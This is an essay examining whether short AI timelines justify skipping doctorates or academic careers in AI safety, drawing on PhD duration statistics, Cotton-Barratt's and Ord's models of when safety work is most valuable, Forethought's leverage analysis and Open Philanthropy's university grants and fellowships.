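# Short AI timelines as a reason to avoid doctorates and academic careers in AI safety

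## The argument that a doctorate takes too long

AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including catastrophe. Some of it concerns law and policy. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes the technical part as a search for ways to prevent AI systems from behaving dangerously. Researchers might test a model for hazardous abilities or study what happens inside a neural network. In most sciences, people learn to do research by taking a doctorate, and many then look for a permanent university post. Since at least 2017, some of the people who fund, organise or advise on AI safety have argued that this path is too slow for their field, because AI powerful enough to remake society may arrive before the training becomes useful.

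AI of that kind is usually called transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though forecasters define it in several ways. A person's AI timeline is their probability distribution over the date when AI of some stated capability arrives. Someone might give transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years and a 50% chance within twenty-five. Their median forecast is then twenty-five years, which is easily mistaken for the date when they expect it to arrive. People with short timelines put substantial probability on arrival within about ten years, so this forecaster arguably has short timelines despite the much later median. A student can therefore take the worry seriously without believing that transformative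 AI will probably arrive before they graduate.

### How long the academic route takes

A doctorate takes 3 to 7 years depending on the country, according to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a forum post by someone who quit a German doctorate in technical AI safety. For people who finished computer science doctorates in the United States in 2024, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients* gives a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, 6.8 years from the start of graduate school and 8.0 years from the bachelor's degree. Their median age at completion was 30.4. These figures exclude people who dropped out.

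The median time to complete an American doctorate in computing barely changed between 2014 and 2024. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* reports a median, across computing as a whole, of 5.7 years from programme start in 2014, 5.8 in 2019 and 5.6 in 2024. If the case against a doctorate grew stronger over that decade, it must therefore be because the AI forecasts or the alternatives to a doctorate changed.

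European programmes are often shorter. In a survey of 217 universities for *Where does European doctoral education stand 20 years after the Salzburg Principles?*, the European University Association (2025) found that 40% reported an average of three to four years for a full-time doctorate, 28% reported four and a half, and 26% reported five or more. (European students usually arrive with a master's degree, which narrows the real gap.)

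The tenure track follows the doctorate. It is the probationary period that an American academic serves before a university grants or refuses a permanent post. The American Association of University Professors set out the standard limits in its *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*: probation should last no more than seven years, and the university should decide at least twelve months before it ends. A student who enrols today, finishes in the median time and finds a post at once could wait nearly twelve years for a tenure decision.

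The complaint about lost time applies mainly to the doctorate, not to all twelve years, because assistant professors do research from their first day. The AAUP holds that they should have the same academic freedom during probation as the rest of the faculty. The tenure track does postpone job security, and it may also postpone their willingness to choose an unfashionable subject.

### The premises

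Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Transformative AI may arrive within N years, where N is small (ten, say).
2. Safety research that people do after it arrives counts for little.
3. A doctorate delays a person's useful work by about five years.
4. A faster route gives comparable skill.
5. So the faster route is better.

Premises 1 and 2 are forecasts about when AGI will arrive and how much anyone can still change afterwards. Premises 3 and 4 are about training, and someone with no opinion about AI could check them. Evidence for one pair does not support the other. For example, the arrival of AGI in 2030 would not make a six-month course better at producing scientists.

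The second premise usually rests on two plausible but uncertain claims. The first is that AI that can do most intellectual work would presumably do most safety research too. The second is that developers would by then have already made the decisive choices about how such systems behave.

Critics object most strongly to premise 3. Doctoral students already do research, so a student with a relevant topic loses much less than five years. A careers adviser raises this objection, among others, in the post *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*.

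The faster route in premise 4 mostly means either a fast fellowship or direct hiring. A fast fellowship is a paid, mentored research programme that lasts weeks or months and takes people without a doctorate. In direct hiring, an employer takes people into safety research without requiring a doctorate first. The premise also assumes that the student can get in. Even *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* concedes that middling-to-good doctoral programmes are often easier to enter than companies or safety organisations, and it recommends a doctorate as a reasonable fallback for people who have tried those and failed.

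The argument also has a logical gap, because premise 1 is qualified with "may" but the conclusion is unqualified. If the chance of arrival within ten years is 10%, then in the other 90% of cases the person with the better training might do better work for decades. To reach its conclusion, the argument needs some way to weigh the short scenario against the long ones.

### Cotton-Barratt's four ranges

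Owen Cotton-Barratt (2017), of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, stated the argument early and clearly in a talk on what AI means for effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. He showed a graph of machine learning researchers' estimates of when high-level AI would arrive. The estimates differed widely between researchers, and almost every researcher spread their own probabilities over a wide range of dates. He therefore split the future into four time ranges and considered what a person should do in each.

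If AI is 0 to 10 years away, there is no time for long processes. Someone who plans to take a computer science degree and then a machine learning doctorate before starting research is "too late". It is already possible to guess who the important actors will be on this timescale, so Cotton-Barratt suggested that well-placed people talk to them and offer help. He thought many others might have no meaningful way to engage.

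The advice changes for timelines of 10 to 25 years. Ordinary training makes sense again, because people have time to build careers, networks, institutions and academic fields, and to win over colleagues who have no influence yet but may gain it later. At 25 to 60 years, today's leading people may be retiring and their fields may have changed paradigm several times, so he recommended building sound foundations for both technical work and governance over moving quickly. Beyond 60 years, prediction is mostly unreliable and something other than AI may well have transformed society first, so he favoured broad institutions that would equip later generations to deal with whatever they face.

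His example of a student who is too late starts at the beginning of a bachelor's degree. That degree takes four years, and the American median from there to a doctorate is another 8.0, so the total of twelve years is beyond the range. A student who already has a bachelor's degree and starts a doctorate now would need 5.7 years at the median, and would have about four if AI came at the end of the decade. "Too late" fits his example better than it fits the people who usually hear the argument.

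The talk also doesn't conclude that the faster route is better. Cotton-Barratt said that most reasonable people he knew gave some real probability to all four ranges. He then introduced leverage, meaning how much a year of someone's best work would change the outcome if a given scenario came true. He saw some merit in multiplying each scenario's likelihood by one's leverage in it and working on whichever scores highest. But he warned against applying this rule naively, since leverage falls as other people take up the same opportunities, and one person may have good openings in several scenarios. He preferred a portfolio, in which the community would discuss the probabilities, leverage and diminishing returns together, most projects would keep one main scenario in mind, and individuals would move towards work that the community was neglecting and they were comparatively good at. On that view,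 some students should take doctorates while others go straight to work.

Cotton-Barratt's argument does not include premise 4. He suggested no quicker way for students to train, called technical safety research a "pretty specialized skillset", and told most of his audience not to quit their jobs for it. He also left premise 2 open, saying that one of the big uncertainties was how much influence over the future would remain after AI is developed.

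Later advice with the same structure also includes quick training. Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises a 2026 version by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who describes three timelines for AI that outperforms people at most tasks and draws career advice from each. His timelines range from a couple of years to a few decades, whereas Cotton-Barratt's extended past sixty years. Todd also adds a plan for moving into work on AI risk within months.

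### The same reasoning applied to publishing

Short timelines can make academic publishing, as well as a five-year doctorate, seem too slow. The journalist Celia Ford described this attitude in late 2025 in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article about how safety researchers have built their own system of training, funding and self-publication outside the universities. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, told her that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Hilton was describing this reasoning, not necessarily endorsing it. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world".

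These remarks give different reasons. Hilton's imaginary researcher is worried about how little time is left before a particular date, while Hobbhahn is complaining about pace. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 could make the same complaint as Hobbhahn, because a paper about a model is out of date once the developer has replaced that model. Machine learning researchers, including many with no interest in AGI, post preprints for much the same reason.

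David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia tend to give three explanations when asked why they avoid the usual venues: everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and they are too busy and nobody wants to. Being "too busy" may reflect a belief in short timelines, but nothing else on his list suggests one.

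Some reasons to leave universities would also hold if timelines were very long. Transformer reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, far beyond the means of any computer science department, and that the average computer science doctoral stipend is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Many researchers also believe they must join a company to work on the best models, although some company employees say they get little more access than academics do. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* gives six reasons against a doctorate, including poor mental health, slow feedback and distance from the people who might use the research. It mentions timelines in only one of the six, that a doctorate locks a student in for years.

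Trying to move faster can also lose researchers time. Some researchers in natural language processing told Transformer or wrote elsewhere that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings) ignore the mainstream venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods. A researcher who skips the literature to save three months and then spends six rediscovering what it contains has lost three months overall. It is hard to tell how common this is. One reader objected under the Transformer article that most participants in MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, do publish at a main conference, but gave no figures.

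### Three tests

Enough students have faced this choice since 2017 that the reasoning can be held up against what happened.

The outcome alone cannot show whether a forecast was reasonable. A forecast that gave AI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years is not wrong just because AI did not arrive in that time. It is fairer to compare the forecast with what its author could have known at the time, and with the date when a student who enrolled that year would have finished. Cotton-Barratt warned that false alarms can also do harm, because if people announced that AI would arrive within five years and it was really 25 years away, the public would have stopped listening by the time it mattered.

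Whether earlier work mattered more is the hardest of the three questions to check, because nobody has seen how much safety research is worth after transformative AI. But one can examine whether the work people did in the years they might have spent training changed how developers build and test their systems, or whether a better-trained person could have done it later with little loss.

Selection makes it hard to tell whether faster routes produced researchers comparable to those with doctorates. Transformer reports that MATS is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, and a programme that selective would turn out good researchers even if it taught them nothing. A useful comparison would measure the counterfactual effect, meaning the difference a programme made compared with what its participants would have done without it. The answer also depends on the job. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI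 safety technical research*, a strong software engineer could apply immediately for posts contributing to experiments, whereas a place on a top-ten machine learning doctorate puts someone on track to become a research lead, who chooses the questions and directs the project. A few months' training could be enough for the engineer but far too little for the lead.

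## Models of when safety work is worth most, 2014 to 2026

A student weighing early AI against late AI needs some idea of how much their work would matter in each case, as well as how likely each case is. Researchers at Oxford began to analyse this in 2014, though doctorates were not their main concern. They wanted to know when people should do different kinds of work on existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or suffers an equally permanent disaster.

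### Ord's reasons to wait and to train

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, discussed when safety work is worth most in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He began with what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help against it. Someone who thinks AI is the largest existential risk might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk was more pressing, that she had picked the wrong part of the AI problem, that policy work would have achieved more, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway. She would have known better if she had waited, so other things being equal, work is worth more the later people do it.

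Several other effects favour earlier work. Course setting is work that changes a movement's direction, and doing it sooner wastes less effort. Self-improvement builds lasting abilities, which a person can use for longer if they acquire them early. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord reckoned that money in a bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and that an early hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of later work. Serial depth matters for projects whose stages must happen in order. If safety requires a long chain of discoveries, having many researchers at the end may not make up for a late start.

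Self-improvement is the clearest reason to train first, and Ord gives a university degree as an example. He says the improvement must last and need little upkeep. A doctorate probably meets that condition where it teaches someone to choose and carry out a research project, but less so where it teaches particular machine learning methods, because that knowledge quickly goes out of date.

Nearsightedness also favours training, if it is general. Ord argued that flexible resources such as money and political influence suffer less from nearsightedness, because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter. A student who spends five years on a narrow thesis about the wrong problem is no better off than the woman in his example. Growth gives doctorates some indirect support, since people who hold them can supervise students, and Ord thought early research might give the field enough academic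 credibility to attract mainstream researchers. Only serial depth clearly favours starting research at once. Ord was least certain about this effect, and the business examples he knew of needed a head start of a couple of years at most.

He concluded that people should put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade and leave most research on specific risks for later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He took his dates from a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among a subgroup of leading AI researchers. He inferred that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away. A student who began an American doctorate in 2014 would have finished in about 2020, roughly two decades before that period.

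The argument is weakest where it treats a median date as the amount of time available. If there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, there is a 50% chance of having less time than that. A reader of the Global Priorities Project essay made a related objection. If AI might come in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research will happen after year 20, then someone who works now does a much larger share of the total in the 10-year case. Another reader replied that people who start early take the easy problems and leave harder ones for everyone else, so the effects cancel out. That is roughly right if everyone knows the deadline, because only the total amount of work matters. It fails when the deadline is uncertain, because people who planned to work later may never get the chance.

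### The direct value of an extra year's work

Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled uncertain deadlines mathematically in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, two years before the talk in which he described some students as too late. He compared the problem people face if roughly human-level AGI first arrives within 20 years ("AI soon", or S) with the one they face if it first arrives in 20 to 70 years ("AI later", or L). He left out anything beyond 70 years because current work probably matters less in that case.

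One model calculates the value v of a little extra work on a problem as the probability p that people will face that problem, multiplied by the chance m that the extra work solves it. To estimate m, the model assumes that the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of effort, because people are so unsure how hard the problem is that their guesses range over several factors of ten.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a problem might take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, and the true figure is equally likely to lie in each factor of ten (10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on). Then 100 researcher-years give a 25% chance of success, 1,000 give 50% and 10,000 give 75%. Raising the chance from 25% to 50% takes 900 more researcher-years, while raising it from 50% to 75% takes another 9,000. One extra researcher-year is worth about ten times as much to a field that will do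 100 researcher-years of work as to a field that will do 1,000. In general, the chance of success added by one extra researcher-year is proportional to 1/r, where r is all the relevant work that the problem will receive before the deadline.

Work also achieves less if people aim it badly, so Cotton-Barratt included a nearsightedness factor, n. That makes m proportional to n/r, and the two problems compare as follows:

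v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The ratio p(S)/p(L) is how likely AI soon is relative to AI later. The ratio n(S)/n(L) is how well people can aim today's work at the near problem relative to the distant one. And r(L)/r(S) is how much more work the distant problem will receive in total. That last ratio counts in favour of AI soon, because an extra year does more good where there will be less other work. (Strictly, Cotton-Barratt noted, one should average 1/r rather than r. A small chance that almost nobody works on a problem then counts for a lot, since one more researcher would be so valuable there.)

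Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave him estimates of these ratios, and of a fourth that he needed for another model.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L), probability | 8, after a discussion | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L), how well people can aim the work | 5 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S), total work before the deadline | 5 | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
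| h(L)/h(S), work already done | 5 | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on AI soon comes out about three times as valuable as extra work on AI later. AI soon is less than a quarter as likely, but work on it has 15 times the leverage (1.5 × 10). Most of that leverage comes from the factor of 10, so the result depends heavily on the expectation that far more people will work on AI safety in later decades.

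### When work breeds more work

The direct-value calculation assumes that a person's work now has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted this, so he also built a growth model that makes the opposite extreme assumption: the total work on each problem grows exponentially, driven by the work already done. In this model, adding 1% to the total today makes the total 1% larger at every later date.

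Because success depends on the logarithm of the total, an extra 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is 100 researcher-years or 100,000. The deadline therefore drops out of the calculation. What remains is how large a contribution is relative to h, the work done on that problem so far:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on AI soon is now about two-thirds as valuable as work on AI later.

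Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results. The growth model favors later work because it assumes that growth continues until the deadline, but Ord had already pointed out that movements plateau once they have reached the people easiest to recruit. The model also assumes that the two problems are independent, though a researcher who joins the field to work on one can presumably switch to the other.

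The medians rest on uncertain inputs. The direct-value formula gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 with the highest, while the growth formula gives 0.17 and 17, though no single researcher need have held either extreme set. The estimates also came from a small and probably like-minded sample, a handful of colleagues at one institute. Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion, and he hesitated to take the output at face value. He drew only modest lessons from it. Neither scenario is more valuable than the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than an ordinary opportunity in the other. He also concluded that work on the AI-later scenario is valuable mainly because it attracts more people, and that the models "weakly suggest" the field should pay more attention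 to the AI-soon scenario.

### Twenty years is long enough for a doctorate

Cotton-Barratt defined "soon" as within 20 years, so even the figure of 3.3 is not an argument for skipping a doctorate. A student who enrolled in 2015 and took the American median of 5.7 years would have finished in about 2021, with about 14 years of the period left. He chose the cut-off as a point where strategies might naturally diverge, and he invited readers to pick another.

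In the direct-value model, delay alone doesn't make work less valuable. The value of extra work depends on the total amount of work done on the problem before AI arrives, so if AI arrives in 2034, a researcher-year in 2030 is worth as much as one in 2016. It may well be worth more, since people will know better what to work on. A student who trains first loses out if AI arrives before they can use the training.

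The institute's median of 0.22 implies about an 18% chance that AI arrives soon, given that it arrives within 70 years. If that 18% were spread evenly over the twenty years, only about 5% would fall before our student graduated. This understates the loss, because in the earliest scenarios the fewest people will have worked on the problem and each contribution matters most. But on these numbers the student would probably have had time to graduate before AI arrived.

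The report includes some guidance on what to study. Cotton-Barratt thought that if AI was coming soon, the best choice was direct work on the safety problem, perhaps with bold assumptions about what kind of AI would arrive, so that researchers would solve at least some cases in time. If AI was coming later, Cotton-Barratt favoured work such as encouraging people into safety careers, which could take decades to produce results. A student persuaded by the 3.3 could have responded by choosing a thesis topic that would be useful if AI came within two decades.

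### Forethought's three dates

By 2026 the dates under discussion had moved much closer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from 22 January 2026, compared worlds in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and called these short, medium and long timelines. Counted from 2015, 2027 and 2035 fall within the period that Cotton-Barratt had called "soon", and 2045 falls within the one he had called "later".

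The note is about leverage and leaves aside how likely each date is. Some people argue that very short timelines offer the most leverage because fewer people are preparing for them and because they carry a higher risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. Forethought replied that longer timelines let the field accumulate more money, researchers and understanding. It also argued that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to go well, so one has to multiply the reduction in risk by the value of that future. Neither of the 2015 formulas includes this factor.

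Two researchers, identified in the note only as Mia and Will, separately estimated this value. Each multiplied four probabilities, all assuming no AI takeover: that the world avoids extreme concentration of power (fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything), that it avoids other catastrophes, that people with good enough values gain influence, and that those people don't then go wrong in reflecting on their values or bargaining with others. Mia's figures for 2027 were 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 0.21. Her figures for 2035 were 80%, 96%, 65% and 55%, or 0.27. Will's estimates were much lower, at 0.044 for 2027 and 0.068 for 2035.

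The future is therefore worth 29% more on medium than on short timelines by Mia's estimates and 54% more by Will's, which Forethought summarises as 30–50%. Short timelines score worse mainly because of the risk of extreme power concentration. Both researchers also rated 2045 below 2035, chiefly because they expected authoritarian governments such as China's to have more influence by then. (Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, although the note gives 0.14. The correction narrows the gap with 2035 but does not close it.)

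By these numbers, a person who could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world for short timelines to offer more leverage. Forethought found it plausible that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately would have at least that much more effect in the 2027 world. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, the field will probably be short of capable people, and there is little time to train more.

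Funders, by contrast, would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in under two years. With more time they can build organisations and train researchers, and may eventually pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research under human control. Forethought therefore advised funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035. For work that aims to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, it tentatively favoured focusing on even longer timelines.

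Like a funder, a prospective doctoral student holds a resource that takes time to put to use. Someone who enrols in autumn 2026 will be little more than a year into the degree at the end of 2027. If they finish in the median time, they will graduate about three and a half years before the end of 2035. A fast fellowship could get the same person into safety work before the end of 2027, but with perhaps a year's experience, they would not be what Forethought meant by people who are ready now.

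The 30–50% estimate shouldn't be given much weight. Mia and Will wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have ranked short timelines highest. They thought the conceptual point mattered more than the numbers.

### A portfolio across dates

Ord returned to the question in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought. He argued that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because well-informed forecasters disagree and many of them are individually very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading advocate of short timelines, thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027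 to beyond 2050.

Ord's own forecast is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

He listed completing a doctorate among projects that can have large benefits, but only after some years. His worked example was a book, which takes about five years from planning to real influence. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book keeps roughly 80% of the value he would otherwise have expected. He had previously thought it was too late to write another book, but now believed he had overrated that argument. He guessed that if someone's best option took 5 to 10 years to produce results, it would still be their best option about half the time once they took timelines into account. He added that AI safety is probably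 more neglected now than it will be later, which is a separate reason to do direct work now and in some cases matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

A 20% loss is a more plausible estimate for a book than for a doctorate. Doctoral students do some useful research, but most of the return on a doctorate comes from the decades of work that follow, which AI could cut short. On Ord's median, a student who starts in 2026 and finishes in 2032 has only an even chance of getting about six years as a trained researcher. Someone who skips the doctorate would start sooner and face the same end date. The comparison therefore depends on how much better the trained researcher's years would be, which a careers adviser has expressed as a break-even multiplier.

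Ord supported his case with long projects that worked. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close, and he still meets people who work on these risks because they read it. About ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show what a long project can achieve, but Ord chose them knowing how they had turned out, so a student can't use them to estimate how often such projects fail.

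In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview released in August (Wiblin, 2026), Ord disagreed with people who tell everyone to pick projects that will show results almost immediately. He said the chance that AI comes first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half, but a project with 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative would still be worth far more.

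The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the multiplier. His examples are things like international treaties, new institutions and senior government careers, where a factor of ten is at least conceivable. It would be a remarkable claim about a typical doctorate, but a doctorate needs a much smaller multiplier to break even. A project that loses 20% of its value to the risk of early AI has to be 1.25 times as good as the quick alternative, and one that loses 50% has to be twice as good.

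Ord prefers that people specialise, so that somebody is working on each plausible period but no individual has to prepare for all of them. He thinks people who are well placed to achieve something now should carry on, and people with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to influence over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. He told Wiblin to imagine a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or only after ten. The town needs an evacuation plan because it can't build earthworks within a year. But if it only plans an evacuation and the eruption comes in year ten, it has wasted years it could have spent building earthworks.

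On this view, the right advice for the next student depends on what everyone else is doing. Ord thinks governments pay far too little attention to early AI. He suspects that the safety community pays too much, and that it may have gone beyond hedging against early AI to betting on it. He isn't sure, because the full portfolio is hard to know, and that makes the portfolio argument much harder to use for choosing a career.

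He also warned people against choosing the plan they would regret least. Someone who spends years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete will feel like a "chump", but the decision may still have been a good one. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt had worried about the opposite embarrassment, that people would avoid work on early AI because they would look silly if they spent twenty years on it and AI didn't come early. Both could be right about their own time, since a researcher planning for AI within a decade may have felt out of place in 2015, while by 2026 one planning for 2040 may feel that way in some circles.

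### Research that takes years

Choosing a research portfolio requires some idea of which research suits which timelines. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a statement of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, roughly distinguishes between "anytime" measures, which a developer can quickly apply to its current systems if it has to, and foundational research, which could take many years to produce results but might provide greater safety.

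Google DeepMind concentrates on the anytime measures because it is highly uncertain about timelines. It finds it plausible that powerful AI, meaning a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, will arrive by 2030. It uses "short timelines" to mean that such a system arrives before the end of the decade. Its main plan consists of methods that fit into the way companies already build models, such as monitoring what a model does and training it on the kinds of input that make it misbehave. The plan leaves out agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems), the science of deep learning, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification. Shah and colleagues still consider these worth funding as longer-term bets. They argue that the emphasis on anytime measures suits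 a leading developer's main approach and leaves room for others to work on the rest.

The division affects training as well as research. Someone who wants to improve monitoring can learn on the job, using the systems to be monitored. Theory and formal methods generally need more mathematics and less computing power, and can proceed more slowly, so they suit universities better. Ord's point about serial depth also applies most strongly to them. Research that needs ten years has to begin long before anyone knows whether those ten years are available, and it will be useless if they aren't.

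Shah and colleagues also lend some support to the idea that safety research by humans will count for less once AI is powerful enough. They believe AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in safety to keep pace with advancing systems. They expect this to happen gradually, with AI first assisting researchers and then taking over harder and harder tasks. People would still need efficient ways to check the results. A doctoral student who graduates during that transition may spend less time doing research than judging research done by AI. Five years of academic training could be decent preparation for that.

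## University grants and doctoral fellowships from AI safety funders

Several funders who worried about AI arriving within decades still paid for doctorates. The largest was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), an American grantmaker that gets most of its money from the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy published a forecast of transformative AI a few months before it made its first large university grant, so one can compare its beliefs about timelines with its funding.

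### Why an earlier date favoured universities

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, called this estimate moderately robust. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. Open Philanthropy later restated the forecast as at least 10% by 2036. (Its researcher Ajeya Cotra went on to publish far more detailed forecasts.)

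Karnofsky put limited weight on surveys of AI researchers, because he believed most people answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three friends who worked in AI: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He admitted they were not a representative sample, and that nobody had data or arguments good enough to justify confidence about dates.

A 10% chance of AI arriving within 20 years is much lower than what people now mean by short timelines. If that 10% were spread evenly over the period, a student who enrolled in autumn 2016 and took the American median of 5.7 years to finish would have faced about a 3% risk of AI arriving before graduation. Karnofsky's figure was a minimum, but even at three times that risk, the student would have had a better than 90% chance of graduating first.

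Karnofsky still considered a 20-year timeline urgent for a philanthropist. He explained in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that grants to build a field can take a very long time to produce results, so a funder who wants an established field in 20 years has to start early. He had also changed his mind about the value of early research. He used to give a lot of weight to the argument that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that early safety work would be irrelevant. That argument is weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, presumably because the methods have less time to change.

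So for Karnofsky, a nearer date for transformative AI was a reason to start slow academic projects. This is compatible with a student deciding that a doctorate is too slow, because the two decisions are made with different amounts of time left. A field founded 20 years before transformative AI can train several generations of doctoral students, while a student who enrols four years before it arrives will probably not finish.

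Karnofsky also had reasons that did not depend on when advanced AI would arrive. Few people at the existing safety organisations had much experience of mainstream AI research, and mainstream researchers had little professional incentive to study the risks. He wanted leading researchers to take leading roles in this work. He expected to fund, among other things, academic centres and fellowships that would train people in both machine learning and its dangers. Even if the early research proved useless, he argued, it would leave more technically trained people thinking about the problem. Ord had called this effect "growth" two years earlier.

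### A centre at Berkeley

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) at the University of California, Berkeley, announced a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy on 29 August 2016. The grant launched the centre under Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. The centre's possible research topics included how a machine could learn what people value by observing their behaviour.

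The reasons Open Philanthropy gave in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* all concern building a field. It hoped the centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps work on it full-time, and that a well-funded group at a major university would establish the subject as part of machine learning. It had the impression, from studying earlier philanthropy, that successful attempts to build new fields very often included new academic centres. It also expected guaranteed long-term funding to help Russell recruit. None of these reasons requires a particular AI timeline, although a field takes years to build.

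Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast to check its own judgement. It gave a 50% chance that, after two years, the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers considered reasonably good.

Open Philanthropy gave the centre another $200,000 in November 2019 for research by graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. In January 2021 it renewed its support for five years to expand research and student training. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* puts the renewal at $11,955,246, more than twice the founding grant, but Good Ventures revised the figure in April 2024, so the original award may have been different. The renewal suggests that Open Philanthropy was satisfied with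 the centre, but it does not show how the 2016 forecast turned out.

The objection that doctoral students already do useful research is especially strong at a centre like this, where the supervisors work on safety themselves.

### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

In May 2018 Open Philanthropy began to fund doctoral students directly. It chose seven from more than 180 applicants and set aside about $1,245,000 for them over five years (*Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*). It looked for applicants with academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the large-scale, long-term impact of AI a central focus of their research. The fellows had a broad mandate to decide which research was most valuable. Open Philanthropy wanted to support a few promising researchers and build a community around them, with gatherings once or twice a year. It described the programme's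 purpose in the same terms in 2020.

By October 2021 the fellowship offered up to five years of support and could be renewed. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Asya Bergal, 2021), a call for applications posted to a mailing list for women in machine learning, listed a $40,000 annual stipend, tuition and fees, and $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research costs. Students who already had funding could also apply.

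| Class | Students | Approximate total | Average per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

The five classes add up to 40 students and about $8.7 million. The cost per student was highest in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* and lowest in its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*. The 2021 count is uncertain because *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* lists four students, but Good Ventures counts five, at a cost of about $1.3 million.

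The fellowship probably led few extra people to start doctorates, since six of the seven students in the first class had already started one and the seventh was about to. The money could still affect what they studied and whom they met. Someone who thought doctorates were too slow could have supported the programme, because persuading a second-year student to work on safety immediately adds a researcher to the field, who will be fully trained within about four years.

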